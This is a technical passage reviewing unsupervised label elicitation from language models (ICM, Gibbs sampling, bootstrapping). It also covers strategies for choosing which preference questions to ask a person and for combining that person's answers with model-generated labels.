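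The formula for U also explains why Wen and colleagues sometimes had to lower α. Each new case adds the logarithm of a probability, which can't be positive, so it raises mutual predictability only if it makes the other labels predictable enough to compensate. Otherwise mutual predictability falls, a large α magnifies the loss, and the search rejects one case after another. Lowering α from 50 to 20 has the same effect on this part of the score as multiplying the temperature by 2.5. Wen and colleagues adjusted α based on the speed of the search, without looking at any correct labels. In a test with 128 cases, ICM took an average of 2.0 steps per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K.

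### ICM's benchmark results

Wen and colleagues used the labels to train or prompt Llama models, then measured the models' accuracy on new cases. They compared ICM's labels with gold or human labels and with labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model.

| Task | ICM labels | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% |
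| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Blog posts: which author is a man? | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% |

ICM scored within about a point of training on gold labels on all three tasks that had gold training labels. The TruthfulQA result is the least informative because the consistency rule for that task leaks gold labels. Five human annotators scored only about 60% on the blog task, so ICM drew out an ability that people could not have taught the model with their own labels.

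The basic algorithm needs every labeled case to fit into one prompt. For longer texts, Wen and colleagues used a batch version that starts with the model's own labels for all cases and splits the cases into groups. They trained a model on every group but one, used it to relabel the group left out, and settled contradictions in favor of the most confident label. This version has no accept-or-reject step, so the score can fall. They used it to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

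Comparing the reward models themselves is more relevant to someone who can ask only a few questions. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but lost on average to one trained on 5,000 human labels. So the search is most useful when human labels are scarce, at least for a concept like helpfulness that the model already has.

### Bad starts and traps

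The search builds on eight random labels, so Wen and colleagues tested whether errors in those labels reduce its accuracy, using TruthfulQA and an 8-billion-parameter model. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with eight wrong labels caused a moderate drop in accuracy. They attribute the search's robustness to its ability to revisit and correct early labels.

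That ability is limited when a wrong pattern covers every case. The earlier example with honesty and unit tests included the mirror-image labeling, which makes lying and hacking the harmless options. Each of its labels had a probability of 0.60 given the other three. ICM always picks the more probable label in step 3, so it would return the same labels every time. The temperature can't help, because it affects only whether the search accepts a change, and here step 3 never produces one. The sensible labeling scores much higher, but reaching it requires changing all four labels, which no single step does.

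This may be why starting with a label for every case worked badly. With only eight labels, the model's existing knowledge has more influence on each new label, and fewer labels can support a wrong pattern. Any answers the person has already given could be the starting labels, although Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this would make little difference for familiar concepts.

### The Gibbs sampler

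Qiu and colleagues use a standard statistical method called a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one randomly chosen label at a time. It avoids this particular trap because it doesn't always take the more probable label. It starts with a label for every case and has no accept-or-reject step. The sampler raises each of the model's probabilities to the power β and rescales them, so a label with probability 0.8 comes up 80% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 3. At β = 1, it would change a label in the mirror-image example 40% of the time.

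The convergence theorem described earlier implies that the sampler's long-run probability of being at a given labeling is proportional to 2^(βχ), where χ is coherence. To see why, consider two labelings that differ in one case. If the order of cases doesn't affect coherence, we can put that case last, so the two coherences differ only in the final term. The ratio of the two target probabilities therefore equals the ratio of the probabilities with which the sampler draws the two labels. Moves between the two labelings balance in both directions, so the distribution stays the same once the sampler has reached it.

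For language models, coherence depends somewhat on the order of the cases, so the theorem holds only approximately. Even where it holds exactly, it describes only how often each labeling turns up in the long run, not when the best one will first appear.

The sauce example shows how large the difference can be. Mayonnaise on both burgers and fries is the most coherent choice, with probability 0.3. Suppose that each combination with mayonnaise on only one of them has probability 0.001, and that the other four are reduced slightly to 0.174 each. In the long run, the sampler has mayonnaise on both 30% of the time at β = 1 and 69% of the time at β = 4. The theorem holds for both settings, but a sampler that starts with mustard and ketchup has to pass through one of the improbable combinations to reach mayonnaise on both. From that start, it draws mayonnaise about once in 350 steps at β = 1 and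 about once in 1.8 billion steps at β = 4.

Qiu and colleagues claim that each step of their method takes little computation and that the sampler reached coherent answers in a workable number of rounds in their experiments, but not that the method finds the most coherent labeling quickly in general.

### Searching for too long

The main test used GSM8K and a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The model had to produce the numerical answer to each problem, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no label. Each of 100 runs had its own set of 100 problems and lasted 40 rounds. To save computing time, the best-performing version used a random quarter of the current answers as examples in each round and redrew the rest. On average, half of the draws used the starting prompt instead of the current examples, because in early trials the sampler had sometimes settled on a narrow set of poor answers.

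Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round, typically around round 20, averaged 45.9%. Taken at face value, this means that searching for too long lost about half of the possible gain.

Most of that apparent loss probably comes from picking the best of 40 rounds after the fact, which favors rounds where accuracy happened to fluctuate upward. If accuracy varied around a constant average with a standard deviation of five points, the best of 40 independent rounds would still be about 11 points above average.

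In Qiu and colleagues' second set of 100 runs, accuracy averaged across runs peaked at 45.7% in round 30 and ended at 44.9%, while the best rounds of the individual runs averaged 56.2%. Stopping every run at round 30 would have gained less than one point. Gaining the other 10.5 points would have required gold labels to identify each run's best round. On 200 problems that the sampler never used, average accuracy rose from 30.5% to a peak of 39.3% in round 24 and ended at 38.1%. The second set ended nine points higher than the first, although the setup was meant to be the same, so any single figure from these runs deserves some caution.

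An experiment on style provides better evidence of over-optimisation. Qiu and colleagues ran the sampler for 2,048 rounds on 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike and, presumably, more coherent, but hardly better. Qiu and colleagues say they chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and that two others gave less consistent results.

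The same thing could happen to preferences. Someone might want blunt replies to technical questions and gentle ones to personal questions, and a long search could apply one of these preferences to both kinds of question. To limit the risk, Qiu and colleagues suggest stopping earlier, lowering β or including fewer cases. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy requires correct labels, which the user lacks, so it's safer to fix the number of rounds in advance, perhaps after a trial on a similar task with known labels.

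### Cost and reliability

ICM is slow. Mahbub and colleagues report that a single search took four to six hours. Their test on 13 countries, with four splits of the data for each, needed 52 searches, or more than 200 hours of computing before any restarts. This is a particular problem when the search alternates with questions. If a person answered 20 questions, with a new search after each, the searches would take 80 to 120 hours. Asking several questions between searches would reduce the total time, but the questions would be chosen with less information.

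Computing mutual predictability makes ICM slow, because every time ICM considers a new label, it has to recompute the probability of each label it already has. Labeling n cases therefore takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, which is 33,000 for 256 cases and two million for 2,000. Shrivastava and colleagues found that labeling 256 cases took hours with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end AI chips (H200s).

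They also had trouble reproducing the results. When they ran Wen and colleagues' code on Alpaca with the same settings, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 cases. On the blog task, accuracy reached 65% and then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. But one of Wen's co-authors independently replicated the original findings with a different model and separate code, and Mahbub and colleagues got good results on their surveys. ICM can evidently work, but a user can't assume that a particular run has worked.

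Shrivastava and colleagues call their simpler method *bootstrapping*, because the model's own labels become its examples. In detail, their most successful version goes like this:

1. Ask the model to label a random subset of the cases, with no examples.
2. Make the labels logically consistent, giving priority to the most confident ones.
3. Put eight of these labels, half "yes" and half "no", into a prompt and use it to label another random subset.
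4. Make the new labels consistent, and use up to 128 of them as examples for labeling the remaining cases.

The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of cases. Labeling 1,000 cases took about 40 minutes with 128 examples in the final prompt, and a few minutes with 32. Further rounds or more examples improved accuracy by one or two points at most. Models that Shrivastava and colleagues trained on such labels closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on gold labels. This roughly matches ICM's published results and takes a small fraction of the computing time.

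The comparison doesn't show which method is better for preferences. Prompts containing a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the corresponding gap for prompting, so a better search has little room to improve results on these benchmarks. The data sets were also roughly balanced between "yes" and "no", and had no misleading pattern more prominent than the right one. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 to 30,000 cases, results improved by around ten points with gold labels but mostly didn't improve with bootstrapped labels. They didn't test bootstrapping on the values of a country or a person.

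Still, bootstrapping seems the better default when the search has to run again after every few answers, because it's quick enough to do so. A user can try ICM once at the end to see whether it finds a higher-scoring labeling.

### Restarts

Every method here except the exact solvers depends on chance, so it is hard to tell from one run whether the search has found the best-scoring labeling. Mahbub and colleagues ran ICM from several random starting points and kept the labeling with the highest score. If a single run has a 20% chance of finding the best labeling, ten runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once.

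To make the scores comparable, all the final labelings should cover the same cases, and the same model should score them with the same α. For coherence, the cases should also be in the same order or orders. The degenerate solution can have the highest score, so it's worth checking the share of "yes" labels before keeping the top-scoring labeling.

It helps to compare the runs' labels as well as their scores. If the scores are similar and the labels agree on nearly every case, the search has probably found a stable answer, although the runs share a model and can share its mistakes. If the scores are similar but the labels differ, more searching won't help, because the score doesn't favor one labeling over the others and only the person can decide between them. Widely different scores mean that the search is unreliable and needs more restarts or different settings. Agreement also needs to be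 compared with the level expected by chance, which is 82% for two unrelated labelings that are each 90% "yes".

Restarts also show how much a new answer from the person affects the labels. If two runs with the same answers typically differ on 100 labels, a difference of 80 labels after a new answer may be entirely due to chance.

A small trial can test whether the search finds the best-scoring labeling. Twelve cases have 4,096 possible labelings, and scoring them all by mutual predictability takes about 25,000 prompts, fewer than a full ICM search on 256 cases. If the search regularly misses the best labeling of 12 cases, it's unlikely to do better with 2,000.

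## Choosing which question to ask next

If there are 2,000 cases and the person is asked only 20 questions, they never see 99% of the cases. A selection rule scores each possible question and picks the one with the highest score. The scores depend on a model of the person, so the rule can waste questions if that model is wrong.

### Lowest confidence

The simplest rule, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the label the model is least sure of. If p is the model's probability of "yes", the score is the entropy

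H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

In the earlier example, A, B, C and D had strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1. The model gave A over D a probability of 8/9, which has an entropy of 0.50 bits. The probability was 4/5 for A over C and B over D (0.72 bits each) and 2/3 for the three neighboring pairs (0.92 bits each), so the rule picks one of the neighboring pairs.

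The probability that a label is wrong has to allow for the chance that other labels are wrong too. Mutual predictability doesn't do this, because it takes all the other labels as given. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to the sensible pattern for the four harmlessness cases and to its mirror image, in which every label is flipped. Each label then has a 50% chance of being wrong. But any three labels still determine the fourth, so a rule based on mutual predictability would select no question.

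### Disagreement among good labelings

Restarting the search would expose this problem, since some runs would return one pattern and some the other. *Query by committee* picks the question on which several good labelings, or several plausible models of the person, disagree most. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, use the score

H(average of the p_n) − average of the H(p_n),

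where p_n is the probability of "yes" according to committee member n.

If the members are finished labelings, each p_n is 0 or 1 and the second term is zero. A case then scores 0.97 bits if ten runs split six to four on it, and 0.47 bits if they split nine to one.

The second term matters when the members give probabilities. Suppose five members give 0.9 and five give 0.1 on one question, while all ten give 0.5 on another. The average is 0.5 for both, so uncertainty sampling ranks the questions equally. The committee score is 0.53 for the first and 0 for the second. On the second question, every member gives both answers the same probability, so the person's answer wouldn't show which member is right. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' example of such a question is whether "table" is a positive or a negative word.

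### Expected information gain

The committee score approximates a more general quantity, the *expected information gain*. If z stands for whatever is unknown about the person, the gain from a question is

I(answer; z) = H(z) − E[H(z | answer)],

which is the current uncertainty about z minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the answer.

Suppose a person has a ranking of four replies, A, B, C and D, and all 24 possible rankings are equally likely at first. The person says they prefer D to B, which leaves 12 rankings. Asking them to compare A and C would leave six whatever the answer, a gain of 1 bit of information. Asking them to compare A and B would leave eight or four, an average gain of 0.92 bits. The better next question is therefore A and C, because its expected gain is larger.

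But a more informative question doesn't always lead to more correct labels. If each pair gets its more probable label, either question raises the expected number of correct labels from 4.17 to 4.67 out of six.

The difference can be much larger with many cases. Suppose one label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" and is independent of all the others. Another has a 70% chance of being "yes", and ten further labels are certain to match it. Asking about the first label provides 1 bit of information about the whole labeling, while asking about the second provides 0.88 bits. But the first answer increases the expected number of correct labels by 0.5, and the second increases it by 3.3.

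One solution is to score each question by how much its answer would reveal about the labels of other cases. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams et al., 2026) does this for survey questions. It used data from 3,956 people in the US and UK to learn how answers to different questions are related. For a new person, it picks the question whose answer should reveal most about a set of target answers. It stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the accuracy gained from having all of a person's answers, while standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%. The result reflects the system's stopping rule as well as its choice of questions, and the respondents were simulated from stored survey answers.

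### Optimal design

A different tradition, *experimental design*, chooses questions that together measure the person's preferences precisely. As in Zhao and Jun's setup, z is a case's feature vector and θ stands for the person's preferences. If a share π_i of the questions goes to case i, the *D-optimal* design maximises

log det(Σ π_i z_i z_iᵀ).

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible values for θ. Suppose the two features are how much warmer and how much more detailed the first reply is. One question about (1, 0) and one about (0, 1) give a determinant of 0.25. Replacing the second question with (0.9, 0.1), which nearly repeats the first, lowers the determinant to 0.0025. The rule therefore favors questions that differ from each other.

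Mukherjee and colleagues extended this method from single items to lists of replies. They proved that the D-optimal design also minimises the largest variance among the lists' predicted ratings, a criterion called *G-optimality*. The design doesn't depend on the answers, and it needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists, where d is the number of features.

In a test on 2,000 pairs of chatbot replies, the method needed 300 questions to match the lowest error that the closest competing methods, including random selection, reached with 1,000. The test somewhat favored the method because the simulated answers followed the formula it assumes. Mukherjee and colleagues note that random selection is known to be competitive when the cases cover the range of features fairly evenly.

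### Zhao and Jun's case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun argue that D- and G-optimality are the wrong goals for binary labels. Both criteria measure only the width of the confidence interval for z·θ, but the label depends only on the sign of z·θ.

Suppose the interval for one case runs from 0.5 to 2.5, and for another from −0.2 to 0.4. A rule that looks at width picks the first, whose label is already settled. The second interval is much narrower but contains zero, so its label is still in doubt. Zhao and Jun measure the *remaining uncertainty* of a case by how far its interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

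min(−lower limit, upper limit) = D(z) − |z·θ̂|.

θ̂ is the current estimate of θ, and D(z) is half the width of the interval. The first case scores −0.5 and the second scores 0.2. The formula combines the two earlier approaches. D(z) favors poorly measured cases, as optimal design does, and subtracting |z·θ̂| favors predicted near-ties, as uncertainty sampling does.

The simpler of their two algorithms is greedy. It fits θ̂ to the answers so far, chooses the case with the most remaining uncertainty for the next question, and repeats until the budget runs out. They illustrate its advantage with d cases that each depend on a separate feature. One case is a near-tie with a margin |z·θ| of ε, and the rest have a margin of 1. A G-optimal rule requires about d/ε² questions because it spreads them almost evenly across the cases, while the greedy rule requires about d + 1/ε². With ten cases and ε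 = 0.1, that is 1,000 questions against 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The other algorithm comes with a guarantee:

1. Ask a warm-up set of questions chosen by G-optimal design, and fit θ̂.
2. Find the mix of questions that best narrows the intervals of the unsettled cases.
3. Ask those questions, refit θ̂, and treat a case as settled if |z·θ̂| exceeds a threshold.
4. Halve the threshold and return to step 2, until every case is settled.
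5. Ask all the questions from steps 2 to 4 again, and fit the final θ̂ to the new answers alone.

The repetition in step 5 is necessary because the theorem behind the confidence intervals assumes that earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm labels every case correctly. The main term in the bound on the number of questions is proportional to

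ρ* = min over λ of max over z of [variance of z·θ̂ / (z·θ)²],

where λ is the share of questions given to each case and the variance is per question asked. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, whereas ρ* is small when the person's preferences are clear and grows as the closest pair approaches a tie. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit for any strategy that is reliable for every possible θ. If no preference is more one-sided than 88% to 12%, that limit contains at least 0.84ρ*, so no such strategy can improve on the main term by more than a constant and logarithms.

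The guarantee is no help with a budget of 20 questions. With just two features, six cases and δ = 0.05, the warm-up formula alone requires more than 90,000. The theory also assumes that asking the same question again produces an independent answer, which is plausible for a large pool of annotators but not for one person, who will remember what they said.

The experiments used more practical versions. Zhao and Jun tested the greedy algorithm against five others on a set of real comparisons between chatbot replies, asking 50 questions at a time and averaging over 50 runs. The greedy algorithm consistently predicted held-out preferences most accurately. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the resulting reward models to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger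 reward models scored the greedy algorithm's picks higher on average than those of each of the other algorithms, though some differences were within the margin of error.

The algorithm with the guarantee also settled the most labels in a simulation with 60 clear preferences and 40 near-ties, both after 10,048 answers and after 20,000. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than any other method. It kept selecting questions about the near-ties, which all tested much the same thing and gave little information about the other features.

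### Can people answer near-ties?

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, warn that people give unreliable answers when two items are nearly identical. They add that very different items are also hard to compare, because they lack common ground. In their model, the person is a point w in a space of features and prefers whichever item is closer. The probability of preferring p to q is

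Φ((‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (σ₀√(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴))),

where Φ turns a number into a probability and σ₀ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose there is one feature, the person is equally likely to be at −1 or 1, Φ is the logistic function and σ₀ = 0.25. Three possible questions give these results:

| Positions of the two items | Model's prediction | Chance that the person picks the closer item | Information gain |
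|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 50% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| −1 and 1 | 50% | 98% | 0.87 bits |
| −10 and 10 | 50% | 75% | 0.19 bits |

The model's predictions are equally uncertain for all three questions, so uncertainty sampling doesn't distinguish between them. Information gain is highest for the middle one, because the person can answer it reliably. Nadagouda and colleagues also want questions whose answers the model can't predict. They disagree with Zhao and Jun about how the person's reliability depends on the items.

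Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "near-tie". Two replies can tie because they are almost the same, or because they differ in ways that balance out, as when one is more accurate and the other is kinder. In the logistic model that Zhao and Jun use, an answer adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information about θ. For a given z, this is largest at a tie, but it also grows with the square of z's length, and z is short when the replies are similar. The near-ties in their simulation had vectors of length 0.15, compared with 1 for the clear preferences. One answer about a balanced trade-off of length 1 therefore gives about as much information as 44 answers about near-ties like those.

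Nadagouda and colleagues assume, without testing it, that people are unreliable when judging similar items. Other studies offer indirect support. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that in votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies, the median share of ties was 11.4% across pairs of chatbots but 21.1% across closely matched pairs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that human annotators agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality.

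*ReFigBench* (2026) compares scientific figures redrawn by AI. An automated judge agreed with people's choices 46.7% of the time when its scores for two figures differed by less than two points, and 87.0% of the time when they differed by more than ten. These percentages measure agreement between different judges, so they don't show how reliable one person is. Two people can disagree about a close pair even if each would give the same answer every time.

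Zhao and Jun's approach makes most sense with many annotators, a large budget and a need to get every label right. With one person and 20 questions, it's better to avoid pairs whose replies are nearly the same. An error on such a pair also matters less, since the person would be almost equally happy with either reply. Balanced trade-offs are still worth asking about unless the person finds the replies too different to compare, because the answers reveal which qualities the person values more.

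### Evidence for random selection

Careful selection doesn't always beat picking questions at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two while training language models with *direct preference optimization*, which adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The replies came from the model being trained. The selection rule first chose the prompts with the most varied replies, then the pairs with the widest gap in estimated quality. Because this rule favored clear preferences, the study doesn't test whether it helps to ask about near-ties.

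The experiments used four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, trained to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels in place of people. The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With the full GPT-5 as judge, the win rate was 54.7% for random selection and 49.0% for active selection. Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and nine seconds with random selection.

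Active selection did help in some cases. When Gemma-2B, one of the smaller models, was trained for harmlessness with a judge called Beaver, random selection lowered its average score on general ability tests by 9.6 points. With active selection, the score hardly changed, and the win rate was 75.9%, compared with 54.9% for random selection. But a high win rate can be misleading. In one run with the same model and judge, the win rate rose above 70% even though the model ended up giving only empty replies.

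Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have strong priors: they learned so much in their original training that they need only light steering, which almost any varied sample of their replies can provide. This is plausible, but they tested only one selection rule and didn't vary the strength of the priors separately. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that its active selection method makes better use of preference data, so the negative result may not apply to every rule.

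### When only a handful of questions are possible

Training runs like these use thousands of labels, enough for a random sample to cover most of what matters. With only five questions, a random sample can easily miss it. Suppose a user cares about three of 15 qualities, such as brevity or the use of examples. Five random questions, each about a different quality, cover one of the three on average and miss all three 26% of the time.

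Strong priors are also less helpful for one person's tastes. A model that can predict which replies most people consider good may still be unable to predict whether this person likes jokes. Computing time matters less when the person's attention is the main constraint, although a three-minute wait between questions would still be too long.

These differences favor choosing questions carefully, but the gain may be modest. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that could ask simulated users five questions about how they wanted problems explained. The system first learned from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together, for example that people who want detail often want worked examples too. Its replies matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time by the study's measure, compared with 68.5% for a system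 trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the learned connections between preferences, and choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation.

So a better model of how preferences correlate may help more than a better selection rule. Saving one question in five is still worthwhile, especially if the rule takes little computing.

The model's estimates of the person are at their worst during the first few questions. D-optimal design did well at this stage in Zhao and Jun's experiment, and it can choose questions without using any answers. A sensible compromise is therefore to start with a varied set of questions and later choose them by remaining uncertainty or expected information gain.

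### Pairs, picks and rankings

Instead of comparing two replies, the person could pick the best of several or rank them all. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared similar formats on a simpler task, teaching a computer whether words are positive or negative. They simulated the answers from existing ratings but timed real people, 83 on picking and 63 on ranking. The total times below are their estimated time per question multiplied by the number of questions.

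| Question | Maximum information | Time per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 bits | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

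The figure of 6.9 bits comes from the paper's formula. There are 24 orders and five places to draw the line, so there are 120 possible answers. The paper's table gives 4.3 bits, apparently by mistake.

Ranking needed by far the fewest questions, but picking took about the same total time. Larger sets provide more information but take longer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated that picking worked best with three words, while ranking kept improving up to ten, the most they considered. These results depended heavily on the response times.

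Those times would be very different for chatbot replies. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. If most of that is reading time, rankings become more attractive. Suppose each reply takes a minute to read and deciding takes no time. A new pair then takes two minutes and provides one label. Picking the best of four replies takes four minutes and provides three labels, while ranking all four takes the same time and provides six. Pairs and picking therefore provide at most 0.5 bits of information per minute, and ranking provides at most 1.15.

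One careless ranking can produce several wrong labels. A ranking also can't contain a cycle, so it hides contradictions that separate questions might have revealed. For long replies to the same prompt, ranking three or four at a time is a reasonable default. If the cases all have different prompts, as in many data sets, there is no larger set to rank, so pairs are the natural choice.

### Batches and random checks

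Choosing each question using all the earlier answers makes the best use of a limited number of questions, but the person has to wait for the computer after each answer. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) therefore chose several questions at once. With ICM, asking 20 questions in four batches of five would need 16 to 24 hours of computing, a fifth of the time needed to run a search after every answer.

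The five highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical. If it's unclear whether the person prefers blunt or gentle replies, for example, all five might be about that. It's better to build the batch one question at a time, each time adding the one that provides the most new information. The determinant from D-optimal design is a convenient measure of this, because near-repeats hardly increase it. If the search is fast, as with bootstrapping, smaller batches are better because earlier answers can guide more of the questions.

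A few questions should be random, because every rule described here can miss mistakes the model is confident about. If the model is 95% sure of a label, uncertainty sampling will probably never select it, even if this person's tastes are unusual and the label is wrong. If 20% of all the labels are wrong, five random questions have a 67% chance of finding at least one error, and ten have an 89% chance.

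Random questions also give a fairer estimate of accuracy. Selected questions tend to be the hard ones, so the labeling will usually do worse on them than on the whole set. The check questions should be drawn at random from all the cases before any other selection, and the search should produce its labels without seeing their answers. Even then, a small check gives only a rough estimate. If five labels out of five are correct, overall accuracy could still be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level.

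With a budget of 20 questions, it seems reasonable to set aside about five for checking. The person can answer them at any point, as long as the search doesn't use the answers until the check is complete. After that, the search can use them, but they can no longer independently test the new labeling.

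## Feeding the answers back into the search

Each answer settles or nearly settles one label, but it is mainly useful for changing the labels the person never sees. Its effect on those labels depends on whether the search uses it as a hard constraint, soft evidence, an example in the model's prompt or training data.

### Hard constraints

Let K be the set of cases the person has answered, and a_i the answer to case i. With hard constraints, the search maximises

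U(D), subject to y_i = a_i for every case i in K.

Mahbub and colleagues held the answers fixed and reran ICM because isolated answers may not steer a model reliably if they conflict with the values it already attributes to a group.

A fixed answer affects other labels through logical rules such as transitivity and through the language model. The answered case appears in the prompt whenever ICM labels another case, and its own term stays in the score. Suppose the model, given the other labels, assigns an answer a probability of only 0.1. At α = 50, that term lowers the score by 115 points. If the search changes the other labels so that the probability rises to 0.5, it recovers 80 of those points.

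ICM needs two changes for this to work. It must never relabel an answered case, either when it samples cases or when it repairs contradictions. It should also set and lock every label that follows logically from the answers. Otherwise the search might keep a label that conflicts with what the person said, because a contradiction lowers the score very little at α = 50.

A new constraint can't raise the best achievable score, because it leaves fewer labelings to choose from. A drop in the score is therefore not evidence that the answer was wrong.

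Hard constraints are attractive because they need no estimate of how often the person makes mistakes, and because every answer has a visible effect. *Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins* (2014) is an early example from database research. The task was to identify product names that refer to the same thing, such as "iPad 2" and "iPad two". If two names both match a third, the method infers that they match each other instead of asking a worker. It assumes that every answer is correct and leaves workers' errors to other techniques.

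### How one wrong answer spreads

Deducing labels from earlier answers reduces the number of questions, but it can also spread a mistake to other pairs. Suppose the answers have linked five product names into one group and four into another. A single wrong "yes" to a pair with one name from each group then mislabels all 20 such pairs.

The same happens with rankings. Suppose the person's true order is A, B, C, D. They correctly say A over B and C over D, but mistakenly say C over A. Transitivity then implies C over B, which is also wrong. If they next correctly say B over D, the resulting order is C, A, B, D. One wrong answer out of four has produced two wrong labels out of six. The labels are still transitive, and the selection rule gives no reason to ask about B and C because it treats that label as settled.

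A mistaken answer causes more wrong labels when the two replies are further apart in the ranking. If someone puts the worst of ten replies above the best by mistake, each of the eight replies in between must be on the wrong side of at least one of them, so at least nine of the 45 labels are wrong, including the label for that pair. A mistake between neighbors in the ranking needn't make any other label wrong, and people presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

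A wrong answer can also affect cases with no logical connection to it. If someone clicks on a long reply by mistake, the model may treat the click as a sign that they like detail, and favor long replies elsewhere.

### Soft evidence

Soft evidence lets the search weigh an answer against everything else it knows. Let q be the estimated rate at which the person's answers are wrong. The search maximises

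log P(D) + Σ log P(a_i | y_i),

where P(D) is the model's joint probability for the labeling and the sum covers the answered cases. P(a_i | y_i) is 1 − q if the answer agrees with the label and q if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the labeling with the highest total is the most probable one given the answers.

The penalty for overruling an answer is log((1 − q)/q), where q is the error rate. In natural logarithms, this is 2.9 at an error rate of 5%, 2.2 at 10% and 1.4 at 20%. As q approaches zero, the penalty becomes infinite, so the answer becomes a hard constraint. At 50%, the penalty is zero and the person's answers have no effect on the search.

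In the earlier example with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, the model's most probable ranking was A, B, C, D, but the person said D over B. The model gives A, B, C, D eight times the probability of the most probable ranking that puts D above B. The search therefore returns a ranking with D above B only if (1 − q)/q is greater than 8, which means an error rate q below about 11%. Answers that point the same way reinforce each other, so if the person also says D over C, the search puts D above both B and C at any error rate below 20%.

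So the result can depend on whether someone sets q at 10% or 12%. A later section covers how to estimate q. A deeper objection is that an unusual taste looks the same as a mistake. Soft evidence discounts the answers the model considered least likely, even though those answers could provide the most information about the person.

For each answer the labeling disagrees with, ICM's score should fall by α times the log-odds that the answer is correct. At α = 50 and an error rate of 10%, that is about 110 points. Subtracting only one point, as ICM does for contradictions, would amount to assuming an error rate of 49.5%, so the answers would hardly affect the labeling. Even with the larger penalty, the balance between the answers and the rest of the score is only approximate, because mutual predictability counts the link between two cases twice, once from each end, and so tends to overstate the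 evidence against an isolated answer. Coherence avoids this double counting, so one can add the answers to it directly.

Qiu and colleagues combine answers with coherence differently. They maximise the share of answers matched minus the error limit from their theorem on coherence, which is lower for more coherent labelings. Overruling one of 20 answers lowers this score by 0.05. With the theorem's δ at 0.05, a coherence gain of about 5.5 bits offsets that loss if the labeling's coherence is around −149, but only 2.4 bits are needed if it is around −25. In the Bayesian score, gains of 5.5 and 2.4 bits correspond to the person making errors on about 2% and 16% of answers, although the person is equally careful in both cases. The formula is meant to guarantee accuracy and does not model human mistakes. The theorem also assumes randomly chosen questions, so the Bayesian score is a better fit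 for answers to deliberately selected questions.

### Answers as prompt examples

Another option is to put the person's answers into every prompt and leave them out of the score. The search then maximises

Σ log P(y_i | x_i, the person's answers, the other current labels),

where the sum covers only the unanswered cases.

With coherence, this is equivalent to hard constraints. If the answered cases come first, their terms don't depend on any later label, so they add the same amount to every labeling. With mutual predictability, the two methods differ, because hard constraints also reward labels that help predict the answers.

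Adding the person's answers to the prompt as examples requires no training, and a language model can infer the reason behind an answer and apply it to very different cases. In Wen and colleagues' task with the "sun" poems, the prompt contained no hint of the rule. Including a few of the person's choices would at least give the model a chance to notice it.

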